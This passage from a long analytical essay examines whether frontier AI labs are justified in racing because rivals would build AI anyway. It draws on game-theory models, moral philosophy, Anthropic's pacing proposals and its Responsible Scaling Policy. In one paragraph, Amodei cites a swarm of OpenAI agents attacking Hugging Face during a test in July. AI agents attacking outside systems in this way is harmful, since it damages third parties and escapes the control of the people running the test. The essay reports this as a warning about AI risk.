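It also gives a rough idea of how much a company's presence might speed everyone up. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs and 75% with three, so the third lab multiplies the risk by about 1.4. In the worked example, the argument for staying holds only up to a factor of 1.19. At 1.4, it would hold only if the careful company's own risk were below 3%, less than a third of its rivals'. The comparison is loose, because Gan's third lab is no more careful than the others and his risks are much higher than those in the example, but it is a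 reason not to assume that one more competitor has a small effect.

Racing also offsets some of the benefit of safety work. When Gan raised the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the labs responded by putting more into capability research as well, and the risk fell only to about 54%.

In these models, a race looks almost inevitable unless someone imposes a rule. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found a wider range of outcomes. In their model, two firms each choose how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, and can change their minds at any time. The level of capability that society can safely handle rises steadily. When the leading firm exceeds that level, there is a growing chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. A firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows.

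When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing at all times is no longer stable, but "pacing" is. In pacing, the leader slows to let safety and its rival catch up, and the two then advance together no faster than safety allows. In between, both patterns are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other. In one numerical example, safety advances at half the top speed of development, and the overall danger of racing is 0.9, within the middle range of 0.5 to 1. Against a rival that races whatever happens, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3448 for each unit of its starting profit if it races and 0.3396 if it slows, so it races. Against a rival that would respond by pacing too, it does better by slowing.

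The firms in the model care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if they also cared about the harm to everyone else, as a safety-focused company should. But such a company may also believe that a rival's lead is dangerous in itself, a motive missing from the model that would make pacing harder. Secrecy also makes pacing harder. If a firm can build a more advanced model in private, it can gain a lasting lead before its rival notices, so in the middle range pacing holds only when companies reveal their progress quickly enough. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

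A bigger disaster makes players more careful in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but it doesn't affect the decision in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). There, each player suffers the same loss no matter who deploys the dangerous system, so the loss cancels out when a player compares deploying first with a rival deploying first. The mission rationale, however, starts from the claim that disaster is less likely if "we" deploy. For someone who believes that, a worse potential catastrophe is a stronger reason to go first.

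### When every company makes the same argument

Altman made the argument about Google, and according to Zarkesh, Anthropic now makes it about OpenAI and other companies. Any company can make the same argument about its competitors.

Suppose two companies are each convinced that their own risk is 6% and the other's is 10%. They can't both be right. If the true figure is 8% for both, and having two competitors instead of one raises all risks by a tenth, then the real risk is 8.8% with both in the race and 8% if either one leaves. But each company, using its own figures and a 40% chance of leading, calculates a risk of 9.24% if it stays and 10% if it quits. So both stay, believing they are reducing the risk, when it would be lower if one of them left.

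One of the two companies might really be much safer, and then its argument would be sound. But its conviction that it is safer is no evidence of this, since people at the less careful company would be convinced of the same thing about their own. A company that claims to be safer needs evidence that its rival's staff or an impartial specialist could check, such as how each company has behaved when caution cost it money.

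The premise that somebody will build the technology anyway has a similar weakness, because the "somebody" is often another company reasoning in the same way. Many people call this a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. A philosophy teacher disputes this in an essay on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. Suppose the other side has agreed to pause. If you pause too, your payoff is zero. If you build, you win a prize W with probability 1 − q, but with probability q your AI destroys everyone and you lose D. Your expected payoff from building is (1 − q) × W − q × D, which is negative whenever q is greater than W/(W + D).

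If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, pausing is the better response to the other side's pause once the chance of doom passes 10%. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Above the threshold, the race is a stag hunt, a game in which each side wants to pause if the other pauses and build if the other builds. The threshold does not depend on how bad losing would be, because neither side loses if both pause. The essay assumes that both sides face the same chance of doom, but a believer in the mission rationale would reject that. One commenter noted that a leader who expected powerful AI to save him from ageing might value winning very highly, which would raise the threshold.

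In a stag hunt, the outcome depends on trust. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if all his competitors paused too, and answered "I think so". Amodei said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) starts from this exchange. In one version of its model, each of two firms would stop if the other did, but neither is sure whether the other is rational or the type that never stops. When trust is low, every stable outcome is a race that ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, the firms may stop at once or may race to the end. When trust is high, there is very little chance that two rational firms race forever.

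A company that trusts its rival too little can therefore help to bring about the race it fears. Trust isn't always wise, since some rivals would carry on, there are more than two of them, and a company that slows down hoping others will follow may lose its place. But "they will build it anyway" is partly a prediction about how others will respond, and a company can influence that response by making verifiable offers. However, Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that even an unfounded threat of antitrust action may deter companies from cooperating on safety, and suggests ways for the United States to give them clearer permission.

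### George the chemist

Philosophers debated a personal version of the mission rationale in the 1970s. In a 1973 essay, Bernard Williams described George, a chemist with a family to support who cannot find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the research will go ahead anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm.

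A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, would probably tell George to take the job. Williams thought this was wrong, or at least much too quick. He believed that each person has a special responsibility for their own actions, as distinct from other people's. He objected that a theory leaves no room for George's integrity if it asks him to set aside his deepest commitments whenever someone else's plans make that efficient. Utilitarians reply that the weapons' victims would care more about how many weapons there were than about George's integrity.

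Jonathan Glover directly addressed the excuse in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He was more sympathetic to judging by consequences, and suspected that refusing to take part can amount to keeping one's own hands clean while other people are worse off for it. But he thought the excuse works less often than people use it, because taking part has side effects, such as the example it sets and its effect on the person who takes part. He also attacked the related excuse that one's own contribution is too small to matter. If a hundred bandits each steal one bean from each of a hundred villagers' bowls, no villager notices the loss of any one bean, but all of them go hungry.

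In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit replied that an act that makes no difference by itself can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. This reply suits a group of companies better than a lone chemist. If two companies each stay in a race only because the other is there, each might be right that quitting alone would change little, and they might still be jointly responsible for the race.

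The mission rationale is stronger than the plain excuse because its believers claim to make things better, not merely no worse. The older chemist made that claim too when he implied that George would slow the research down while the other man would push it forward. Whether George would do so depends on how he acts once he has a salary, a deadline and colleagues he likes, which is the premise about acting on care when it is difficult. The claim also covers only the choice to take the job. If the laboratory later asks George whether a storage tank is leaking, the right answer doesn't depend on how zealous the other man would have been.

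## Evidence on whether a careful company at the frontier makes AI safer

Anthropic's founders built the company around the idea that its example would improve other companies. It has operated since 2021, so outsiders can compare that idea with what happened, whereas the older chemist could only guess how George would behave once he had the job. The record provides evidence on whether rivals copy safer practices, whether a strong new competitor makes everyone go faster, and whether a worried company can do anything besides stay in the race or leave it.

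### Whether rivals copy safer practices

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) describes how the race to the top should work. When a company publishes a safety technique, others can adopt it. When a company is known for acting responsibly, talented people want to work there, and other companies have to match its practices to compete for them. Detailed public analyses of risk also help society oversee the whole industry.

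He denied that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. The idea therefore differs from the fear of a careless rival in the lead, although both give a company a reason to stay near the front. In October he had called the forces behind the race to the top "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier. In a footnote to the November essay he wrote that they still work for a company that isn't leading, only less powerfully. If both remarks are right, a company gains a lot by being close to the front and somewhat less by moving from there into first place, which favours the weak form of the belief.

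The spread of safety frameworks is the best-documented case of possible copying. Anthropic published its first RSP in September 2023. OpenAI published a framework that December, Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, and by the end of 2025 about a dozen companies had one. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's own review credits the policy with getting OpenAI and DeepMind to develop frameworks, an idea that California and New York then wrote into law through SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Anthropic also reported being disappointed that the RSP had not produced agreement on how much risk particular models pose, especially in biology, and that governments had acted slowly.

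Some of this would probably have happened without Anthropic. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks, and that promise may explain most of the later frameworks. OpenAI's is better evidence of copying, because it came within three months of Anthropic's and was also built around capability thresholds. But people at the two companies knew each other and had worried about the same dangers for years, so they could have arrived at similar designs independently. Anthropic's example probably made frameworks arrive sooner and look more alike, but nobody can say how much sooner, and this doesn't show that the frameworks made any model safer. Meta had no framework until early 2025, and its business did not visibly suffer, which is some evidence against the idea that competition forces companies to match a careful rival.

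Amodei's evidence for that competitive pressure comes from hiring. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. When one of them accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down about the practice. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in it.

The mechanism is believable, since AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But his account names neither the practices nor the companies, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. Mowshowitz likes the dynamic, but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will cite a practice they don't care much about and give other companies a false idea of what recruits want. Rival companies could settle the matter by saying what they changed after such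 conversations. Without that, the account rests on the word of someone with a strong interest in its being true.

One instance of copying is easier to date. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Altman's promise directly mirrored the first step of Amodei's plan.

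Rivals have also declined to follow Anthropic. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep* reports that hundreds of companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed a letter in July 2026 favouring a permissive policy on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Anthropic refused to sign, citing the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons, though the magazine suspects that Anthropic really wanted to control the technology. Anthropic also kept supporting limits on AI technology exports to China while, according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI was withdrawing its support.

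In these few cases, rivals followed Anthropic when it published a document or let evaluators in, but not when doing so would have lost them customers or limited their freedom to release models. A different choice of cases might show a different pattern. If this one holds, the race to the top works best on the practices that matter least commercially, and a company cannot count on it to make rivals hold back a profitable model.

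A careful company could also lead rivals to weaken their safety policies by weakening its own. Anthropic's old RSP committed it to pausing if its protections fell short, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and the February 2026 version dropped that promise. Mowshowitz asks why any other company should promise something that Anthropic cannot. His question is reasonable, but it is hard to find a rival that weakened its policy because Anthropic had. OpenAI had already allowed itself, in April 2025, to relax its requirements if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

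A better candidate for a race to the top running in reverse is the weaker document that Anthropic wrote to comply with SB 53. In a list of complaints that Mowshowitz reproduces, Nathan Calvin says Anthropic was the first company to write such a "frontier compliance framework" in addition to its main policy, and that the framework has nothing binding about models a company uses only internally. Other companies could now do the same and cite the industry's most safety-conscious member as precedent, but Calvin's complaint establishes only that Anthropic went first.

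### Whether the company speeds up the race

Mowshowitz also objects to the race to the top because he thinks Anthropic is racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, at the same time, and that its example draws others into both races. If even the safest current practices are badly inadequate, as he believes, the safety gains don't make up for drawing more companies into the race to superintelligence. Amodei accepts part of this. He writes that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and that Anthropic has spent six years trying to manage this tension.

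The oldest version of the accusation concerns what several of Anthropic's founders did at OpenAI. Amodei co-led the team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. According to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), he wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips in a supercomputer that Microsoft was about to deliver, when a few dozen was considered a large number. Some colleagues argued that growing the models gradually would be more scientific and more predictable. Amodei wanted OpenAI to go as fast as possible and then delay releasing the result, to have a longer lead. In January 2020, he and other future founders of Anthropic also published their findings on scaling laws, which describe how language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and size. Critics say this showed competitors how to build better models.

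Hao's reporting counts against the defence given at the time, that someone else would soon have done the same work. Google had invented the transformer, the type of network behind these models, but its leaders did not make large language models an urgent priority until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and Chinese investors also waited. So the first premise of the mission rationale, that somebody will build the technology anyway, was probably weaker in 2019 than Amodei's team supposed. One critic estimates that the team's work sped up AI development by a few years or more, but this is a guess, because no one can rerun the period without them, and OpenAI released ChatGPT almost two years after they had left. The episode is also weak evidence of what Anthropic itself has added since. Anthropic did not release its first Claude model ahead of the others, and today several companies would be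 building such systems without it.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this speeds up its work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #194* that the finding led many people to bring forward their forecasts, though he thinks some of them overreacted. METR's figure is the strongest evidence on speed because it comes from outside the company, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic is causing its rivals to go faster.

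On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the MisAnthropic Statement, which opens with the claim that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Anthropic went public the next day, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The signatories say that Anthropic has built a reputation for responsibility while racing toward superintelligence, weakening its commitments and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* lists among them the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and co-founders of Hugging Face and xAI. The signatories include both people who want AI to advance faster and people who want it to slow down.

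The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* puts the number of signatories at more than 1,000. Anthropic concentrated on making models good at writing code, which is also the skill AI needs to build AI. The Center says that this focus has led Anthropic to advance recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors, more aggressively than any other company. It adds that Anthropic used this progress to attract investors, telling them that faster development was "strengthening our leadership position".

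Anthropic's statements to investors are good evidence that it sees speed as an advantage and expects AI to make it faster. How it compares with other companies is much less certain. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a report hostile to Amodei's proposals, says that Logan Kilpatrick, a Google product leader, said in September that Google was also seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. A thousand signatures show how far distrust of Anthropic has spread, but the signatories had no inside knowledge of how fast each laboratory was moving, and some have founded companies in the same industry.

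The Center also argues that critics have gone easy on Anthropic because its leaders are "roughly" the only funders of AI safety work, and researchers fear losing grants or jobs. The funding claim is hard to reconcile with Open Philanthropy's long record of large grants. But it is plausible that fear of losing grants or jobs discourages criticism, so the field's silence may not mean approval.

Anthropic's answers are scattered. On lobbying, the complaint rests largely on the draft federal bill, leaked earlier in the autumn, that would have overridden parts of state law. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied at the time that any override should be narrow. Mowshowitz quotes him in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* as saying that Anthropic would revise the text so that states clearly kept a role in setting standards for independent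 evaluators. Mowshowitz found this better than a defence of the draft but still unacceptable. Amodei went further in his November essay, saying that federal law should be mainly a minimum and that states should be free to go beyond it in most areas.

On speed, he pointed to the company's record. He wrote that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, and he announced a delay to its next model. These are real sacrifices, but a company can make them and still cause other companies to hurry.

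CA23 describes Anthropic's plan as racing ahead and then using its lead for safety research, and defends this strategy more fully than most critics do. In an essay published on 29 November, eleven days after the MisAnthropic Statement, CA23 argues that lasting safety from extinction is very hard to achieve and that Anthropic's plan is one of very few that go all the way to it. CA23 adds that the strategy might even be the best available if the danger of AI pursuing its own goals turned out to be negligible. CA23 also argues that people today are not especially moral, which might justify a well-meaning company in gathering power, and considers Anthropic's models obviously better behaved than OpenAI's in the everyday sense.

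Some of these arguments are easier to check than others. Outsiders can compare how two companies' models behave, and a clear difference would support the premise that Anthropic is the safer developer, at least for current systems. The argument about human morality is more troubling than reassuring, because it applies to the people at Anthropic too. Even if a plan is the only complete one on paper, it can still fail at a particular step.

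One of CA23's criticisms concerns such a step. The plan needs a lead long enough for the safety research, and CA23 predicts that the lead will last less than a month. Amodei's estimates are longer, though they describe the race in general rather than that final stage. Freedom Bunker quotes him as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

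Neither estimate is a measurement, and public releases are a poor guide because companies keep their best models to themselves for a while. The disagreement still matters, because a company with a lead of a few months could use some of it to be careful and remain in front. A six-week delay would erase a lead of under a month, and the company would have sped up the race for very little benefit. In the worked example, staying stopped being worthwhile once a company's presence raised everyone's risk by about 19%. Nobody has estimated the real figure, so both the claim that Anthropic has accelerated the field too much and the claim that its good influence outweighs the acceleration are judgments.

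### Between staying and quitting

Critics sometimes grant that it might be right to build dangerous technology in order to build it more safely than others would, and ask what else the company then owes. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026), says he isn't confident whether building it is right. But he is confident that a company that takes on this responsibility also takes on a greater one, to do everything it can to change the circumstances that made the choice necessary. It could press for rules that bind its rivals, offer to slow down if they do, or slow down a little by itself and see what happens.

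For some time, the largest companies made their support for a pause conditional. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic would back a pause if several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop under the same conditions. That month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, OpenAI argued that no single company should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments must set the rules. Both positions are defensible, and neither required the company to act until others did.

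In July, staff pushed for more with "Pacing the Frontier", a call for coordinated slowing. Amodei took up the phrase in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for the change. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, which he took as a warning about what a more capable swarm might do. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Now, he argued, even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

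His plan had three steps. Companies would admit the outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states, above all China. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* explains two details relevant to the second step. Governments might have to give companies limited antitrust exemptions so they could discuss safety together. Checkpoints could also link the pace of progress to the evidence, so that a model reaching a certain capability would need to demonstrate particular safety properties before going further.

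Competitors responded favorably to the proposal. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* also lists Demis Hassabis as a supporter. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that it had talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing development. These responses are some evidence against the assumption that rivals will race whatever happens. Governments were less receptive. Trump rejected the idea of slowing down, and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI.

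By the start of December, the concrete steps were mostly ones individual companies had chosen to take. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The company said no incident had prompted the delay, and that it would extend the delay if its safety work was not far enough along. Mynavi News (2026), a Japanese outlet, reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than a hundred others, while small-scale research continued. Anthropic also said it had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

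Anthropic's other step was a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, though safety research may continue. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days almost absurd. He had earlier compared the race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85.

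Amodei aims to gain a year or two. Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the dangerous stage. With the 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted, six waits would total 84 days, which falls far short of Amodei's aim. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants for everyone, they would total 360 to 540 days, or roughly a year to a year and a half, which could come near it. Both totals are upper limits on the time gained, because a company could go on improving its models with older ones while it waited.

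Competitors' conduct was mixed. By late September OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models, a spokesperson told the Associated Press. In November it published how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, had improved over time, and proposed this as a way to track the pace of progress. Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, notes that it had also released two new models by then. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the personal blog Tech Trenches, Anthropic released two models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, and only later paused the general release of new frontier models. The blog also points out that no outsider saw the original November date or could check that pretraining had moved.

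So there is a real option between staying and quitting, and rivals' friendly words make it more plausible than it looked in 2025, though whether it works is still unknown. Amodei's own position on a pause is partly unclear. In January he said that he would prefer a pause that everyone joined. In November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes it can be safe. If rivals are the only obstacle, he should accept a pause that binds them all. If the benefits alone are reason enough to continue, his argument depends less on careless rivals than the mission rationale implies. Mowshowitz has asked him to say which it is. Mowshowitz also notes that Amodei promises to stop if he concludes that AI cannot be built safely, but does not explain how he would find out.

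For an individual employee, the choice between staying and quitting can look starker. The blogger Scott Alexander opposes the view that people at careful companies should be told to quit regardless of what rivals do, which he calls "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". As Mowshowitz summarises the argument in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, and without one the world will need companies full of people who take the danger seriously. Urging those people to leave would undermine that fallback for a better chance at a pause. Mowshowitz replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everybody needs a very good reason to continue, and that leaving while sounding the alarm obviously works.

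The best recent example for his side is Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September brought worries about AI to a much wider public. The Associated Press found that the companies also used the attention to advertise their safety efforts. We can't tell from one resignation how many more it would take to change a company's conduct, and Zarkesh's departure is too recent to judge. Alexander's side is also hard to test, because nobody can observe what a company would have done without the careful people who stayed.

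Anthropic's delay offers some first evidence of how much caution sets a company back. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. The company's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but an index provider was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy. Better evidence is that investors bought more than $81 billion of Anthropic's shares after it disclosed the delay in its 26 October filing for investors, along with a warning that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

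## How safety frameworks let rivals count in a decision

Anthropic chose to delay its next model. A safety framework should settle some choices like this in advance. But the leading developers' frameworks also include clauses about what happens to a company's duties if a rival is less careful, and such a clause can turn the mission rationale into an official reason to proceed.

### From an emergency exception to a starting point

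Anthropic's first RSP, published in September 2023, let the company take rivals into account only in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund, who analysed the policy for the research organisation GovAI, quote its example. Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions if a "clearly bad actor" were developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, and if AI would help with the defence. A competitor that was merely less careful would have fallen far short of this description.

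Anthropic widened the clause in October 2024. It might now lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, even if that developer was not malicious and no catastrophe was near. If Anthropic did so, it promised to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. If the rival in the employee's story were about to release a model that could help novices make weapons, with much weaker filters than her company uses, the 2024 clause could have applied, though the 2023 clause would not have.

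The exception was in a footnote. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Williams and Freund conclude that the commitments had always been conditional in principle. But many people took the promise to pause as binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

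The February 2026 rewrite removed the promise and started from the problem of careless rivals. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic explained that it had previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models, which it called absolute risk, at an acceptable level whatever other companies did. It now argued that society should care about the total risk from all developers, and that one company pausing alone could increase that total. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

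The company now keeps two lists of safeguards. The first covers those it will maintain whatever its rivals do, such as the filters and security controls it turned on in May 2025 to stop people from using its models to make chemical and biological weapons. The second covers recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone, such as security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model.

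Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the default. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't have similar ones. Under the new one, it starts from weaker safeguards and will adopt stricter ones if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead.

The reversal matters most when Anthropic does not know what its rivals are doing. Under the 2024 clause, it could relax its safeguards only if it had some reason to think that a rival was crossing a threshold without equivalent ones, so the strict rule stood when it couldn't tell. Now, if it can't tell whether its rivals are careful, the stricter safeguards remain recommendations. Companies know little about each other's unreleased models, so this uncertainty is normal, and it now favours proceeding.

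### Why Anthropic changed the rule

Explaining the change to TIME, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models, and that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by Futurism. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarises the TIME article, adds that Amodei and the board approved the new policy unanimously. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down on its own unless regulators got involved.

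Kaplan was claiming that pausing would be futile, which a company could believe without thinking itself any better than its competitors. The mission rationale also requires believing that the world would be worse off if those competitors were ahead. Anthropic makes this second claim in the policy, where it contrasts "responsible developers", who would lose their influence by pausing, with the developers who have the weakest protections.

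In its announcement, the company gave reasons that depend less on who is ahead. Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in its tests for biological weapons. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high. A longer laboratory trial did not resolve the question, partly because such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. Anthropic also thought that the political climate was hostile to regulation, and that some of the safeguards it had planned for later models might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. The research institute RAND calls its highest standard of security for AI models "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined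 the intended spirit of the policy.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, published a much longer defence and stressed that the views were his own. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president, so in his case it would be hard to separate any advocacy threat from self-interest and familiarity threats.

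Karnofsky begins with the safeguards that the old policy seemed to require for the next thresholds, including protection from state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without a pause, potentially of years, or something close to one.

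He argued that such a pause would do little good if Anthropic did it alone. Some companies not far behind the frontier would see it as an opportunity. It also wouldn't work as an alarm while tests could not show whether the risk was low or high, and he expected that to last for a long time. A company that stopped in the meantime would look deluded, and its rivals would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also thought that a company's proposal that everyone stop is more credible if the company is winning, much as a chess player's offer of a draw is more credible from the better position.

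Karnofsky thought that a unilateral pause could be the right choice in some future circumstances, but that nobody could describe those circumstances well enough in advance to make a binding promise. He also wrote that he wouldn't want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked like a real alternative.

Later events partly tested Karnofsky's predictions. Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei's call in September for a slower pace, and investors did not punish Anthropic for the delay it disclosed in October. So a company can act cautiously in public without looking deluded or losing its investors. But Amodei made his appeal from near the front of the race and after an alarming incident, as Karnofsky's argument would recommend, and Anthropic's six-week delay was far shorter than the pause Karnofsky had in mind.

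His defence is also much more careful than the slogan "better us than them". He argues that a particular act would fail, and most of his reasons would apply even to a company that thought itself no better than its rivals. Someone could accept his whole defence and still want the people who measure a model's danger to ignore the race entirely.

### How the marginal risk procedure works

A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that the risks from Anthropic's own systems are "relatively lower" in light of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

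An example with invented figures shows how much this can change an assessment. Suppose that a single poorly protected model on the market creates a 3% chance of a catastrophic attack, and each additional model adds only 0.1 percentage points because an attacker needs just one. If four companies each release such a model, the total risk is 3.3%. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would lower the risk by only 0.1 points. These four contributions add up to 0.4 points, so the companies' marginal analyses leave out the other 2.9 points. The companies have together created a large risk even though each one's figure is correct, much as Parfit argued about acts that harm people only in combination.

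The baseline therefore depends heavily on the word "unavoidably" in the definition. The risk from a rival's model is unavoidable if the rival would release it whatever anyone else did. If the rival would have waited had Anthropic waited, or would have followed an agreed standard, some of the risk was avoidable and does not belong in the baseline.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, it must assess the absolute risk from every threat it tracks and explain why it believes the benefits justify the risks. It has also promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models.

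Extra requirements apply when two things are true. Anthropic must have determined that the absolute risk from AI systems such as its own, across the industry, is high, and it must be justifying its decision to go ahead partly by a marginal risk analysis. The report must then also cover four subjects:

- what Anthropic knows about how the capabilities and safeguards of its current and future models compare with those of relevant competitors;
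- how these comparisons affected its assessment of the risk;
- the benefits, if any, of keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier, including "considerations related to our mission" and its ability to contribute to safety research and policy;
- what it has done to raise public awareness of the risks and encourage regulation, including its dealings with policymakers and other developers.

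The benefits analysis gives the mission rationale an official place in the decision. Anthropic may argue that the world gains from its presence at the frontier, and must put the argument in writing. This is better than letting a belief that some decision-makers hold anyway influence the decision unseen. But the four subjects do not expressly include the main drawback, that advancing the frontier may make everyone go faster. In the worked example, a large enough speed-up cancelled the whole benefit of staying. Anthropic could discuss this under a general heading for other relevant considerations, but a team that followed the list closely could describe the benefits of leading at length and never mention it.

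The last item resembles the 2024 promise to lobby the US government, and also advice that METR gave when it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. METR suggested that a company that kept going because of its rivals should tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was using an exception and that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky has since said he would tone this language down, because tests turned out to be much worse at proving danger than he had expected. Anthropic's four disclosures require more analysis than METR's advice did, but no statement as blunt as an admission that its work is not safe.

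The chief executive and the RSO normally have the final say on approving the report. If marginal risk analysis "plays a major role in a decision to move forward", the board and the LTBT must also explicitly approve it. Williams and Freund describe this approval as necessary whenever a decision rests partly on marginal risk, but under the policy's wording, partial reliance alone triggers only the extra disclosures.

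The difference could determine who makes the final decision. A report might find the industry-wide risk high and give three reasons to proceed: the model will speed up medical research, its safeguards are improving, and two rivals already sell something similar. The third reason is partly about marginal risk, so the four disclosures are required. Whether the board and the LTBT must vote depends on how much that reason counted. A sensible test would be whether Anthropic would still have gone ahead if the rivals had not existed, but the policy neither sets this test nor defines a "major role" in any other way.

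The requirement applies to Risk Reports, not to individual releases. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. The policy does not specify whether the board and the LTBT would have to vote then.

### What the new rule does to the people who assess risk

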